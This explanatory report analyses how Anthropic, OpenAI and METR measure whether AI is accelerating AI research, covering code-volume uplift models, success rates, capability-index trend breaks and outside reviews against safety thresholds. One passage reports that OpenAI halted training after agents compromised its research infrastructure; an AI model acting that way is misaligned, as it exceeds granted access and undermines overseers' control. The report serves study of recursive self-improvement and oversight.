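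A 52-fold speedup removes 98% of the running time, which is possible only if the original code was extremely slow. If Larkfield's engineers had already tuned their training code so well that only a fifth of its running time was avoidable, neither a person nor an AI could make it more than 1.25 times as fast without changing what it computes. Anthropic itself advises against reading the result as a speedup of real training. The test is more useful for comparing models with one another and with people, and those comparisons show a very large improvement in one year.

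To measure how well Claude Code does everyday work, Anthropic sorts sessions by difficulty and uses Claude to judge whether the agent clearly succeeded without needing corrections. On the most open-ended problems, the success rate reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. The company cautions that changes in the workload can move these rates in the short term, for example if staff give the agent easier problems one month than another.

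### OpenAI's automated research intern

OpenAI set a goal of building an "automated research intern" by September 2026. In *Research acceleration* (2026), it announced that, by its own measurements, it had met this goal. OpenAI defines the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition sets no minimum success rate, so outsiders cannot tell how clearly the system qualified.

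OpenAI's next goal is to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Fortune (2026) describes this as a system that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less human input. People at OpenAI still choose the research priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to train or release larger models.

OpenAI supports its claim mainly with figures on how much its researchers use agents. At the start of 2026, the median researcher used them only modestly. By mid-August, the median researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges outside developers, and a researcher at the 90th percentile more than $7,000. Before June, the agents ran for fewer total hours than the research staff worked. By mid-August, the agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every human workday.

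The gap between $600 and $7,000 suggests that heavy users account for much of this activity. OpenAI also calls everyone in its research organisation a "researcher", including managers and people who maintain infrastructure, so the median user may not spend the day on experiments.

Researchers were also running more experiments. In August, the number per active experimenter was the highest since OpenAI began counting in January 2025. Agents probably helped, but OpenAI notes that its computing power had also grown a lot. More computing power lets researchers run more experiments even without help from AI.

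Researchers at OpenAI posted fewer requests for technical support in an internal help channel during 2026, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that received those requests instead. Attendance also fell at several teams' office hours for researchers with broken experiments, and one team stopped holding them. Troubleshooting used to take up the time of both the researcher and the colleague who helped, so the change probably saved time, though OpenAI does not say how many hours.

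OpenAI sorted its agents' output using Epoch AI's list of research tasks. Code for research and infrastructure was the largest category in January and had grown further by August. Technical help and monitoring of training runs also grew noticeably, but high-level planning remained a very small fraction of the output.

Planning's small share of the work is consistent with OpenAI's statement that people still set the priorities, but OpenAI's method would make planning look small regardless. OpenAI counted tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. An agent might need 100,000 tokens to write and debug a program and only 500 to recommend that a team abandon a project. The recommendation would then count as about half a percent of the work, even if it saved the team three months.

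### Success and human help

OpenAI's most direct test of the intern used an AI classifier to judge how often agents succeeded at tasks that researchers gave them. OpenAI grouped the tasks by how long a person would probably need and left out those whose outcome was uncertain. From January to July, success rates generally rose in several groups. But a person intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours.

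This is weak support for calling the system an intern that can handle tasks of a few days. But an intern who needs help with a day's work may still be useful, and OpenAI's definition allows for human direction. The kind of intervention also matters more than the number, because rescuing a failed analysis can take much longer than answering a question.

In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (2026), the technology writer Ramez Naam interprets OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. If he is right, researchers were using far more AI by the summer without the agents becoming much more reliable at their assigned tasks. That would be evidence against the idea that each generation of agents is rapidly getting better at building the next.

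Naam and OpenAI could both be right if researchers gave the agents harder work as the agents improved. Suppose Larkfield's agents receive 80 short tasks and 20 long ones in January, and succeed at 80% of the short ones and 40% of the long ones. Their overall success rate is 72%. In July they receive 50 of each and succeed at 90% of the short ones and 54% of the long ones. The overall rate is still 72%, although the agents have improved at both kinds of task.

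OpenAI found that researchers were delegating longer tasks and higher-level work more often, so the overall rate could stay flat despite progress. A flat rate for tasks of the same length would be much better evidence for Naam's view, but small changes would still be hard to interpret because an AI judged the outcomes and estimated how long a person would have needed. OpenAI could help settle the question by giving each new model the same set of old research tasks.

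### What happened when OpenAI restricted a model

OpenAI also published figures on its computing power, though it did not give the share that went to safety. The figures cover part of its reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results on tasks. In July, the company temporarily shut down the service that ran this training after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. On 7 August, it imposed further restrictions on Astra, its most capable model at the time, because the model might be skilled at cyberattacks.

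In the following week, the computing power used for Astra-class models in these workloads fell by 59.2%, while that for other models rose by 17.2%. The increase made up for about 85% of the decline, as researchers moved most of the freed chips to models the restrictions did not cover. These percentages imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the computing power in these workloads and that the total fell by only about 2%. A company that reports only how much it has cut back on one model can therefore mislead readers about how much its research has slowed.

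### Why the figures cannot be compared

Anthropic and OpenAI publish several figures that look like answers to the same question:

| Subject | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Agents' working time | Interactive agents worked 6 times as many hours as the people directing them in August | All research agents worked 3.1 times as long as all research staff in mid-August |
| A successful task | The agent clearly succeeded without needing corrections | The agent succeeded, possibly with human interventions |
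| Use of Epoch AI's work | Rates how much of the work AI does | Sorts the agents' output by type of task |
| Value of internal use | The whole company's monthly use at list prices, compared with staff costs | Daily use by the median and 90th-percentile researcher at list prices |

The companies' figures don't show that Anthropic's agents do twice as much as OpenAI's, because the ratio of agent hours to human hours depends on which people are counted. Suppose that half of Larkfield's 100 researchers direct agents, everybody works eight hours a day, and the agents run for a total of 2,400 hours a day. The agents then work six times as long as the 50 people who direct them, who work 400 hours in total, but only three times as long as all 100 researchers, who work 800.

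Definitions of success can differ just as much. If Larkfield's agents complete 60 of 100 long tasks and people step in during 33 of those 60, the success rate is 60% under OpenAI's definition but could be as low as 27% under Anthropic's, if every intervention was a correction.

List prices also make the figures on internal use hard to interpret. Rai reports that the value of Anthropic's own use of Claude first exceeded its monthly staff costs in April 2026 and rose more than 250-fold between January and September. The staff costs exclude pay in shares, which can be a large part of a researcher's income. The value reflects what customers would pay, and serving the model to its own staff may cost Anthropic much less. If staff switch to a model with a list price five times as high, the value rises fivefold even if they use the new model the same amount.

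Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI do not appear to have published comparable figures on how much of their research AI leads, how they monitor research agents or how much computing power goes to safety. This does not show that they use AI less. OpenAI has said that governments should require AI companies, including itself, to publicly track their progress towards recursive self-improvement. Without shared definitions, the figures companies published under such a requirement might not be comparable.

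### Reasons to publish high or low numbers

Anthropic has strong commercial reasons to report a high degree of automation. It sells Claude Code, and Infobae cites the observation that the 90% figure also serves as advertising, because it presents the product as doing nearly all the company's engineering. Anthropic tells investors that each version of Claude helps build the next and that this strengthens its leading position. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) identifies recursive self-improvement as the core of the business plan and notes that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals without it.

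Anthropic and OpenAI both argue that the public needs to know how fast AI is advancing. Anthropic has also called for the industry to slow down, and evidence of rapid automation makes that call more persuasive. The same high figure can therefore attract investors and alarm legislators, so a company that wants to do both has little reason to choose a conservative measure.

Companies have some reason not to exaggerate in a stock-market filing, because investors can sue over false statements about important facts. This mainly protects readers against false numbers, but an accurate number can be just as misleading if its unit is undefined. Anthropic also warns in the filing that third parties have not verified several of its operating metrics.

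Companies also have reasons to publish low numbers, or none. A company that reports very high automation may invite regulation, bring itself closer to the thresholds in its own safety framework, or help competitors. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to withhold information that could speed up other developers.

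In November, OpenAI published figures on its progress in pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. *Perplexity and Intelligence* reports the log-perplexity of OpenAI's models, a measure of how badly they predict the next token. Log-perplexity fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4 and has since dropped below 0.8. OpenAI acknowledges that publishing these figures gives competitors a clearer view of where it stands, but considers shared safety measures more urgent. The figures reflect progress from all causes, so they do not show how much of it came from automation.

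Because these motives conflict, outsiders cannot correct the figures by assuming that companies exaggerate. The most credible figures are probably those that don't benefit the company reporting them. OpenAI had little to gain commercially from disclosing that people had to help with most of the longer tasks its agents completed, and Anthropic had little to gain from reporting a safety share of 6%. Anthropic's 45-fold increase in code per engineer deserves more suspicion, because it is good for sales and the company has not explained what it counted.

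## How AI use is converted into an estimate of faster progress

Even if Anthropic explained exactly what it had counted, estimating the pace of AI progress from its 45-fold increase in code would still take two steps. The first is to estimate the uplift from the extra code, and the second is to estimate the acceleration from the uplift. The alternative is to skip both steps and look for a change in how fast benchmark scores are rising. All of these calculations need assumptions, and a plausible change to just one can double or halve the result.

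### From faster coding to more research

Amdahl's law is the simplest way to take the first step. If coding makes up a share s of a researcher's work and becomes k times faster, while everything else takes as long as before, the whole job speeds up by this factor:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

The denominator is the time the job now takes, as a fraction of the time it used to take. If coding is 40% of the work and becomes eight times faster, that fraction is 0.6 + 0.4/8 = 0.65, so research runs 1/0.65, or about 1.5, times as fast. Making coding 80 times faster would raise the overall speed-up to only 1.65. Larkfield, the invented company, would gain more by keeping the eightfold speed-up in coding and cutting the time its researchers spend on everything else by a tenth, which would make research 1.7 times as fast.

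Amdahl's law assumes that every project needs the same mix of work as before, which cannot be quite right for Anthropic. A researcher who finishes 1.5 times as many projects, each with the usual amount of code, writes 1.5 times as much code. But in the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per person as before. Unless much of that code is unnecessary, they must be using code for things they used to do in another way or not at all.

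In a note from July 2026, Kwa tries to infer the uplift from that eightfold figure. He presents the result as his own opinion, which some of his colleagues at METR dispute, and says that Claude checked the mathematics but no other person did. He assumes that researchers spent half their time coding before AI, that AI helps only with coding, that a line of code is worth as much now as it was then, and that people divide their time sensibly.

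His first model is a Cobb-Douglas function, which economists commonly use for output that needs more than one input:

research output = code^β × other work^(1 − β)

Here β is the share of time that researchers spent on coding before AI. If the amount of code grows by a factor of M and other work stays constant, research output grows by M^β. With M = 8 and β = 0.5, the uplift is √8, or about 2.8. With a coding share of 40%, as in the example above, the uplift is about 2.3, far more than the 1.5 from Amdahl's law. In this model, researchers can make up for scarce thinking time with plentiful code, for instance by running twenty variants of an experiment instead of carefully choosing two.

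How far code can stand in for other work is uncertain, so Kwa also uses a more general function with an adjustable elasticity of substitution, σ. At σ = 0, code and other work are like left and right shoes, and more of one is useless without more of the other. A high σ makes them nearly interchangeable. For each value, he calculates what must have happened at Anthropic to produce eight times as much code:

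| σ | Coding speed-up per hour | Share of time now spent coding | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Impossible | – | – |
| 0.3 | About 114 | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 8.0 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 |

Amdahl's law is the case σ = 0, where the mix of work never changes. If half the work is coding, code output can then at most double, however fast coding gets, so an eightfold increase rules this case out. Kwa also rejects values of σ below 0.5, because he doubts that coding is more than 23 times faster or that staff spend less than 17% of their time on it. Data on how researchers spend their time, one of the metrics Chan and colleagues proposed, would narrow the range further.

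The uplift hardly varies across the table, partly by luck. The effects of a higher σ cancel when code output has grown about 7.4-fold, which is close to the 8-fold growth used here. For the 45-fold increase reported in Anthropic's stock-market filing, the same calculation gives an uplift of 3.7 at σ = 0.5, 6.7 at σ = 1 and 12 at σ = 2. Kwa's method is therefore much less reliable for the newer figure, even if the code is as valuable as before.

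### Is a line of code still worth the same?

AI probably speeds up routine code more than code where a mistake would be costly. Kwa's third model accounts for this by setting the speed-up on high-stakes code to the cube root of the speed-up on low-stakes code. If researchers used to spend half their coding time on each kind, low-stakes code would now be about 23 times faster to write and high-stakes code 2.8 times. The uplift then falls to 2.5, and it stays between 2.3 and 2.7 for the shares of low-stakes code that Kwa finds plausible.

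AI may also use more lines to do the same job. In METR's 2025 trial, developers' finished work contained somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many added lines when they could use AI. Kwa's central estimate is 1.83, which he calls sketchy. Dividing Anthropic's eightfold increase by that figure reduces it to 4.4, which lowers the uplift to about 2.

Other code works, but nobody needed it. Kwa's examples from METR include a diagram of how all the tasks in a project depend on one another, and a complete reworking of a project's statistics for a single sanity check. People may also write code with AI because it is fun.

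His colleague Nate Rush gives these problems more weight. He estimates that if AI code is 1.5 times as long as it needs to be and about half of it has very little value, Anthropic's staff produce closer to 2.5 times as much useful code as before. In Kwa's simplest model, that gives an uplift of only 1.6 times. Rush considers a twofold uplift plausible but objects to drawing such a strong conclusion from a single metric.

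Kwa answers the concern about long-winded code by pointing to when the increase happened. Code per person had reached 2.5 times its old level by the end of 2025, when AI already wrote most of it. It then rose to 5.8 and 8 times the old level in the next two quarters, though the newer models are not much wordier. This argument works well against the concern about wordiness but less well against the concern about useless code, since people will write more of that as it becomes easier to produce. On the other hand, Kwa's models leave out any help AI gives with other work. If AI also made that work 1.3 times as fast, his estimate would rise from 2.8 to 3.2. His final estimate of about 2.5 is a reasonable central guess but should come with a wide range.

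### Timing people instead of counting lines

A company could avoid many of these assumptions by timing people at work. METR did this in a 2025 trial, randomly choosing which tasks experienced open-source developers could use AI for. The developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made their tasks take 19% longer.

If Anthropic's staff overestimated in the same proportion as the trial's developers, the fourfold productivity they reported in March 2026 would be about 2.8-fold. But there is no particular reason to expect the same proportion. Kwa attributes part of the developers' error to inexperience with AI, which is not much of a problem at Anthropic. The trial is better evidence that people can be wrong even about whether AI speeds them up or slows them down.

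The 18% gain in the 2026 follow-up has a different weakness, because developers may have kept the tasks that suit AI best out of the trial. For example, ten tasks at Larkfield might each take ten hours by hand. With AI, four of them take two hours each and the other six take nine hours each. The full set then takes 62 hours instead of 100, a 61% gain in speed. But if the developers withhold the first four tasks to avoid having to do them by hand, the researchers see only the other six and measure an 11% gain.

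According to Kwa, developers eventually preferred working with AI so strongly that METR could no longer run such a trial. METR also surveyed a wide range of engineers and researchers, who put their own uplift at around 2. The field's careful measurements are therefore out of date, and its current figures rely on self-reports, which METR's own trial discredited.

### From uplift to the pace of progress

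Progress speeds up by less than the uplift because experiments also need chips. Kwa accounts for this with a formula from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, which treats the pace of research as labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. Under this formula, an uplift of 2.8 makes research about 1.8 times as fast (2.8^0.55), and doubling the pace takes an uplift of 3.5.

Other estimates of the uplift required are higher. Redwood Research's earlier guess was about 5, and Anthropic wrote in its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview that it would take roughly ten times the fourfold uplift its staff had reported. If each estimate corresponds to a formula like Greenblatt's with a different exponent, the same survey result leads to very different conclusions:

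| Estimate | Uplift needed to double the pace | Pace at an uplift of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt's formula, as used by Kwa | 3.5 | 2.1 |
| Redwood Research's guess | 5 | 1.8 |
| Anthropic | About 40 | 1.3 |

A fourfold uplift would put the company just past a doubling on the first estimate and far short of one on the last. The dispute over this exponent therefore matters at least as much as the one over lines of code, and outsiders have less information to judge it by because Anthropic has not published its method.

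Kwa finds even the moderate answer alarming. Computing power has been tripling every year. By Greenblatt's formula, that multiplies research input by 1.6 annually even without help from AI. If computing power grew eightfold over two years while uplift reached 3.5, research would run about five times as fast. Under a threshold that includes only the part caused by AI, this would count as a doubling.

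Better data on the exponent would be expensive but possible to get. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) suggests that companies give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power and compare the teams' progress. A cheaper option would be to ask managers how much more they would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the chips, or both.

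### When the loop would sustain itself

The pace of progress can double once without continuing to accelerate. Cunningham and colleagues, a group of economists and AI researchers, call an acceleration self-sustaining if AI systems alone can speed up progress, without any growth in outside inputs such as staff or training compute. Even full automation of research does not guarantee this, because ideas may become harder to find.

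Their condition follows one gain in capability around the loop. A better model raises research effort, the combined input of people, AI agents and experiments. More effort makes algorithms more efficient, so the same chips go further in training. More efficient algorithms then produce a better model. Each link has an elasticity, the percentage by which one quantity grows when the previous one grows by 1%, and the loop sustains itself if the three multiply to more than 1:

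return to research × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to efficiency > 1

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the return to research by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by that of research effort. They assume that both have been tripling every year, which makes the return 1. For the last link, they use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which rises by about 6.5 points when effective computing power grows by a factor of 2.7. They have almost no direct evidence for the middle link, but they can calculate that its strength would have to be 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means roughly 15% more research effort for every additional index point.

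If the effect were exactly that strong, each point of progress would eventually lead to one more point. The actual effect seems to be weaker. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when nobody had shown that AI made engineers any faster. Even if the later survey figure of 4 is accurate, productivity has risen by only about 9% per point. A gain of one point then leads to a further 0.6 of a point, which leads to another 0.3, and the effect dies out. To reach the threshold over those 16 points, uplift would have had to grow to about 12. Anthropic's staff did later give METR a figure of around 12, but that was for a more capable model, for which the required uplift is also higher.

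Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loops are not yet strong enough to make acceleration self-sustaining but appear to be strengthening. They call the calculation rough, and two of its inputs could change the conclusion.

One is the growth of algorithmic efficiency. They use an estimate of threefold growth a year for the first stage of training, but also cite an estimate of tenfold growth for the whole process. With the higher number, the return to research doubles and the threshold falls to about 7% per point, so 9% would exceed it. Past growth in the index favors the lower number. Training compute has been growing four- to fivefold a year. Combined with tenfold growth in efficiency, that should have raised the index by about 25 points a year, but Anthropic's version was rising by about 15 points a year before Mythos Preview, much closer to the 17 that threefold growth implies.

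The use of an average is more worrying, because it could hide a recent acceleration. If the first eight of those 16 points made researchers 1.25 times as productive and the last eight accounted for the remaining factor of 3.2, the recent gain would be about 15% per point, which is at the threshold. However, the fourfold figure is probably too high, and a researcher's productivity is only one part of research effort, so the effect on total effort could be smaller. The finding offers some reassurance about the period up to mid-2026 but very little about the year after it.

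The calculation also leaves out the added revenue from better models, which pays for chips and data for the next models. The complete feedback loop is therefore stronger than the calibrated one.

A loop that passes the test may also stall later. Some parts of model training can only improve so far. If the code that runs on the chips already achieves 50% of their potential, AI can at most double its efficiency. AI may also improve quickly at tasks with easily checked results, such as making a program run faster, while choosing a new model architecture remains slow and limits overall progress. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts" for this reason. They also think that, in the near term, acceleration is more likely to stay within mathematics, software and similar fields than to spread to messier work in the wider economy.

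### Looking for a bend in the scores

The capability-index method uses results instead of inputs. A company plots its best model's score over time, picks a break date, and fits one straight line to the scores before that date and another to the scores after it. Dividing the second slope by the first gives an estimate of how much progress has sped up. A large advantage of this method is that it requires no assumptions about the value of code or the importance of chips, but the result depends heavily on the break date chosen.

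Larkfield's best score was 100 in January 2025, 106 in July and 112 in January 2026, a steady gain of 12 points a year. A new model scored 118 in March 2026. If the break is placed in January 2026, Larkfield gained six points in two months, or 36 a year, and the ratio of the new rate to the old one is 3. If the break is placed in July 2025, it gained 12 points in eight months, or 18 a year, and the ratio is 1.5. If Larkfield had finished the same model in May instead, the January break would also have given a ratio of 1.5.

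Anthropic's figures for Mythos Preview show the same effect. The company calculates its own version of Epoch AI's index, which includes internal benchmarks. If the trend line is split at Claude Opus 4.5, the slope rises from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a ratio of 1.86. If it is split at the next model, Opus 4.6, the slope rises from 15.7 to 67.4, a ratio of 4.28. The earlier slope barely changes, so nearly all the difference comes from how many months of ordinary progress the second line includes before the jump. Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview were released only two months apart, which is too short to establish a trend, and Anthropic said it did not know whether the faster pace would continue.

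Evidence from the next model was mixed. Opus 4.7, which Anthropic announced nine days after Mythos Preview, scored about one point above the old trend, compared with almost six for Mythos Preview. The method excluded Opus 4.7 because only a model that beats the company's best score can change the line. Zvi notes in *Claude Opus 5* that Opus 5 later scored 162.1 and was the first Opus on the Mythos trend line instead of the older one. This makes it less likely that Mythos Preview was a fluke.

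A company could make the ratio more trustworthy by basing the break date on something other than the scores, such as the month when most researchers began using agents, and by publishing the result for several dates. Waiting for more models would also help, but would delay the warning.

Even a reliable ratio reflects every cause of faster progress. Anthropic interviewed the people behind the advances in Mythos Preview and attributed the gains it could identify to human research done without significant help from the AI models available at the time. So scores could have risen more than four times as fast with almost none of the speedup due to automation. Anthropic called these interviews its most direct evidence but the hardest to substantiate in public, because the details would help competitors.

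### What Anthropic concluded in its system cards

When Anthropic assessed Mythos Preview, it judged that AI was far from causing a sustained doubling in the company's pace of progress, and that AI was speeding up engineering more than research judgement. In July, Anthropic found that Opus 5 was also below the company's threshold for dramatic acceleration caused by AI. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published on 22 September, states that the company's internal measures "do not show a sustained AI-attributable 2× acceleration". It describes the model as far from able to replace Anthropic's research scientists and engineers.

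METR (2026) tested Opus 5.5 before its release and considered two separate questions. The first was whether AI had already dramatically accelerated Anthropic's research during the model's development. The second was whether using the finished model would do so now. Past scores can help answer the first question, but answering the second requires testing the model itself and judging how staff will use it.

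The system card for Haiku 5.5 reported an acceleration of 1.7. If AI caused all of it, Greenblatt's formula implies an uplift of about 2.6, close to Kwa's central estimate, while Anthropic's own conversion from April implies about 17, more than even its staff have reported. Either much of the acceleration has other causes, or Anthropic underestimated in April how much progress speeds up when researchers work faster.

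## What outside reviewers found when they checked

Anthropic estimated the 1.7 in the Haiku 5.5 system card from its own data. METR has twice checked the company's claims about automated research against nonpublic evidence. In a May 2026 review, it agreed with Anthropic's conclusion but found the supporting argument inadequate. In November, after eleven weeks with internal data, it judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before.

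### The survey behind the February report

Anthropic argued in its February 2026 risk report that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker Claude models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research in any field. It used AI research as an early proxy for other fields, such as biology, because it understands AI research best. Opus 4.6 was not close to doing the whole job of an entry-level AI researcher at Anthropic, so the company considered the risk from automated research very low for now.

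Because most of the autonomy tests had become too easy for the model, this judgement relied mainly on the survey of 16 employees. The key question, according to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest answer on the form was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. All 16 employees could have put the chance at 40%, which is hard to call very low, and still ticked that box.

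Five of the 16 employees first gave a different answer. Anthropic messaged them and reported that they had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or become more pessimistic on reflection. METR saw only summaries of these exchanges but had no reason to think Anthropic had pressed anyone hard. Still, the procedure was lopsided because Anthropic did not message employees who answered "unlikely", even if they had misread the question. The follow-up could therefore only make the model look less capable.

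Anthropic then wrote that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. One of the five had never directly answered the question, and METR objected that Anthropic had counted this as a no. METR published a second version of its review without the objection because it expected Anthropic to correct the error.

The survey's wording may also have influenced the answers. Employees were told at the start that their responses would help rule a higher safety level in or out, and one table covered abilities "that we don't expect to see" in the next three months. Given the results of its own trial with developers, METR also doubted that people can judge how AI affects their work, especially the upper limits of a model they had barely used.

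Two steps of Anthropic's argument had problems that no survey could have fixed. Anthropic had offered no evidence that AI research is an early proxy for other fields, though METR thought it probably is. Anthropic also had not considered the possibility of a large acceleration without full automation.

METR accepted the conclusion anyway, because its own tests suggested that Opus 4.6 could not automate research in the relevant fields, and because the public had used the model for months without any credible report of it doing so. METR would probably have disagreed if it had relied on Anthropic's original evidence alone.

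That verdict is reasonable for Opus 4.6, but it relies partly on months of public use, which a newly released model doesn't have. By the time METR finished its review, Anthropic had already announced a stronger model, Mythos Preview, which the review did not cover. A model that a company uses only internally has no public use to provide this reassurance.

METR recommended a larger survey with neutral wording and an answer option for chances below 1%. It also suggested measures that could give earlier warning, such as the efficiency of training algorithms and research spending. Its next assessment used far more data of this kind.

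### Eleven weeks with internal data

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR staff studied how much AI was accelerating research at Anthropic. According to a summary reproduced in Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the information they saw included benchmark scores for unreleased models, past improvements in training efficiency, the computing power used for training, staff numbers and spending on AI agents. METR also interviewed about 15 key employees, but particularly sensitive topics were off limits and Anthropic withheld a few pieces of information altogether.

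Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, notes that METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models. METR could analyse Anthropic's test results for these models but could not repeat the tests.

In the main benchmark result, Anthropic's best scores on its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). On this measure, Anthropic made as much progress in one year as in the previous two, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*.

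Three unreleased models contributed to this estimate. Anthropic finished training them between July and October, according to The Indian Express. With only the released models, a sceptic could still have treated Mythos Preview as a one-off jump. Adding the unreleased models made a lasting change in the trend more plausible.

The confidence interval leaves out much of the uncertainty. Brinsa explains that it covers errors in the models' scores but not the choice of which models to include in the trend. Building an index also requires assumptions about how difficult its tasks are relative to one another. Solving twenty more of the hardest tasks is a small improvement if they are close together in difficulty and a large one if they are far apart. With different assumptions, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR found that most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

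If the true figure were 1.1, progress would have barely accelerated, so the benchmarks alone cannot establish that it has doubled. METR's broader judgement also drew on the interviews and on non-public evidence. Most of the staff on the project concluded that, on clearly defined tasks, Anthropic's models were getting better at roughly double the pace of the period between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3, and some team members disagreed with their conclusion.

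The result contradicted the reviewers' expectations. METR had thought a marked acceleration unlikely because ideas get harder to find and progress depends heavily on computing power, so other inputs would have had to grow remarkably fast to compensate. Zvi recalls that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. The finding is more persuasive because the reviewers changed their minds, although readers cannot see most of what led them to do so.

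### How much of the acceleration came from AI

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. Anthropic was using more computing power, but that alone does not make progress accelerate. Suppose Larkfield, the invented company, triples its training compute every year and gains 6 index points a year as a result. Continued tripling would explain further gains of 6 points a year, but not larger ones.

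The people METR interviewed gave different explanations for the speed-up. One researcher said colleagues used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they now tried far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Anthropic's staff had not agreed on how much of the speed-up came from AI.

METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration as of October 2026. It believes other causes played a large role in late 2025, which fits Anthropic's earlier finding that the gains it could trace in Mythos Preview came mostly from human research. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Rodriguez describes the reasoning: a wave of hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration, but none of them can explain why it lasted.

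That argument is sensible, but it works by elimination, so its strength depends on how thoroughly METR could rule out other explanations. After a wave of hiring, for example, output can keep rising for a year as new employees learn the job. The 80% figure is also a subjective estimate, best read as "probably most of it", and Anthropic removed most of the reasoning behind it from the public version. News reports have tended to leave out these qualifications.

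Staff told METR that AI still speeds up research mainly by assisting people, though there were signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more. The 12-fold productivity that employees reported came from informal emoji polls on Slack. A few months earlier, they had reported about half that figure for Claude Mythos 5.

A rough calculation supports METR's distrust of these polls. For a 12-fold productivity uplift, the previous section's three estimates of how productivity translates into progress give very different results. Research would run 3.9 times as fast under Greenblatt's formula, about 2.9 times under Redwood Research's earlier guess, and only 1.6 times under Anthropic's own conversion from April. The interviews and surveys are consistent with AI having doubled the pace of progress, as METR said, but also with a much larger or smaller effect.

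METR says its overall estimate could be too high because the index covers tasks with easily checked answers, because METR gave too little weight to causes other than AI, or because Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow. It says the estimate could also be too low because some growth rates had recently risen further, because more automation could bring more acceleration, and because the index has at times understated how fast models' real-world effects were growing.

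The team also looked for anything that might slow progress over the next 12 months, such as a shortage of data, new algorithmic ideas, or computing power for training and experiments. It found no evidence of a significant bottleneck, which is weaker than finding that none exists. METR acknowledges that its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as more information came in, and that it was not confident in the result. Someone who expects progress to level off could fairly reply that companies often don't see obstacles until they run into them.

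### What the August report left out

On the same day as the assessment, METR published a review of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version of the report, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its work a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR had also read the private version, which was less definite. Brinsa reports that Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below 2. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true factor exceeded 2.

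According to Brinsa, METR calculated that one leading indicator in the private version pointed to a factor of 1.97, and thought Anthropic would have informed readers better by calling this about two. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's view that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

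In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR disagreed with the company about acceleration, and thought Anthropic might plausibly have crossed its early-warning threshold by then.

Anthropic's public sentence was defensible as a summary of its best guess, but it conveyed the uncertainty poorly, and the uncertainty mattered most because the estimate was so close to the threshold. If a company's central estimate is 1.97 and its threshold is 2, a small correction to the data could change the answer. A reader of the words "not yet" would assume the estimate was clearly below the threshold.

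The omission also matters because Anthropic's policy can require outside review only for models past the threshold. The company can therefore avoid a compulsory check by judging that a borderline model is not past it, which is the kind of judgement that most needs checking. METR caught the difference only because Anthropic had voluntarily shown it both versions.

### Had Anthropic crossed its threshold?

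METR's figures do not directly settle whether a threshold has been met. Suppose a rule sets the threshold at a twofold AI-attributable acceleration. (The calculation that follows is the author's, not METR's.) At 1.9 times the old pace, the increase is 0.9. If AI caused 80% of that increase, it contributed 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, so the AI-attributable acceleration is about 1.7, which is below the threshold. With the same share, the overall pace would have to reach 2.25 times the old one before AI's contribution alone amounted to a doubling.

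The next table repeats the calculation for both ends of METR's confidence interval and for two other possible shares:

| Overall acceleration | If AI caused 60% of the increase | If AI caused 80% | If AI caused all of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 (lower end) | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| 1.9 (central estimate) | 1.5 | 1.7 | 1.9 |
| 2.8 (upper end) | 2.1 | 2.4 | 2.8 |

At the central estimate, Anthropic's figure stays below 2 even if AI caused the whole increase. At the upper end of the interval, it is above 2 for all three shares of the increase attributed to AI. Whether the figure exceeds 2 therefore depends more on where the true value lies in the interval than on how much of the increase AI caused.

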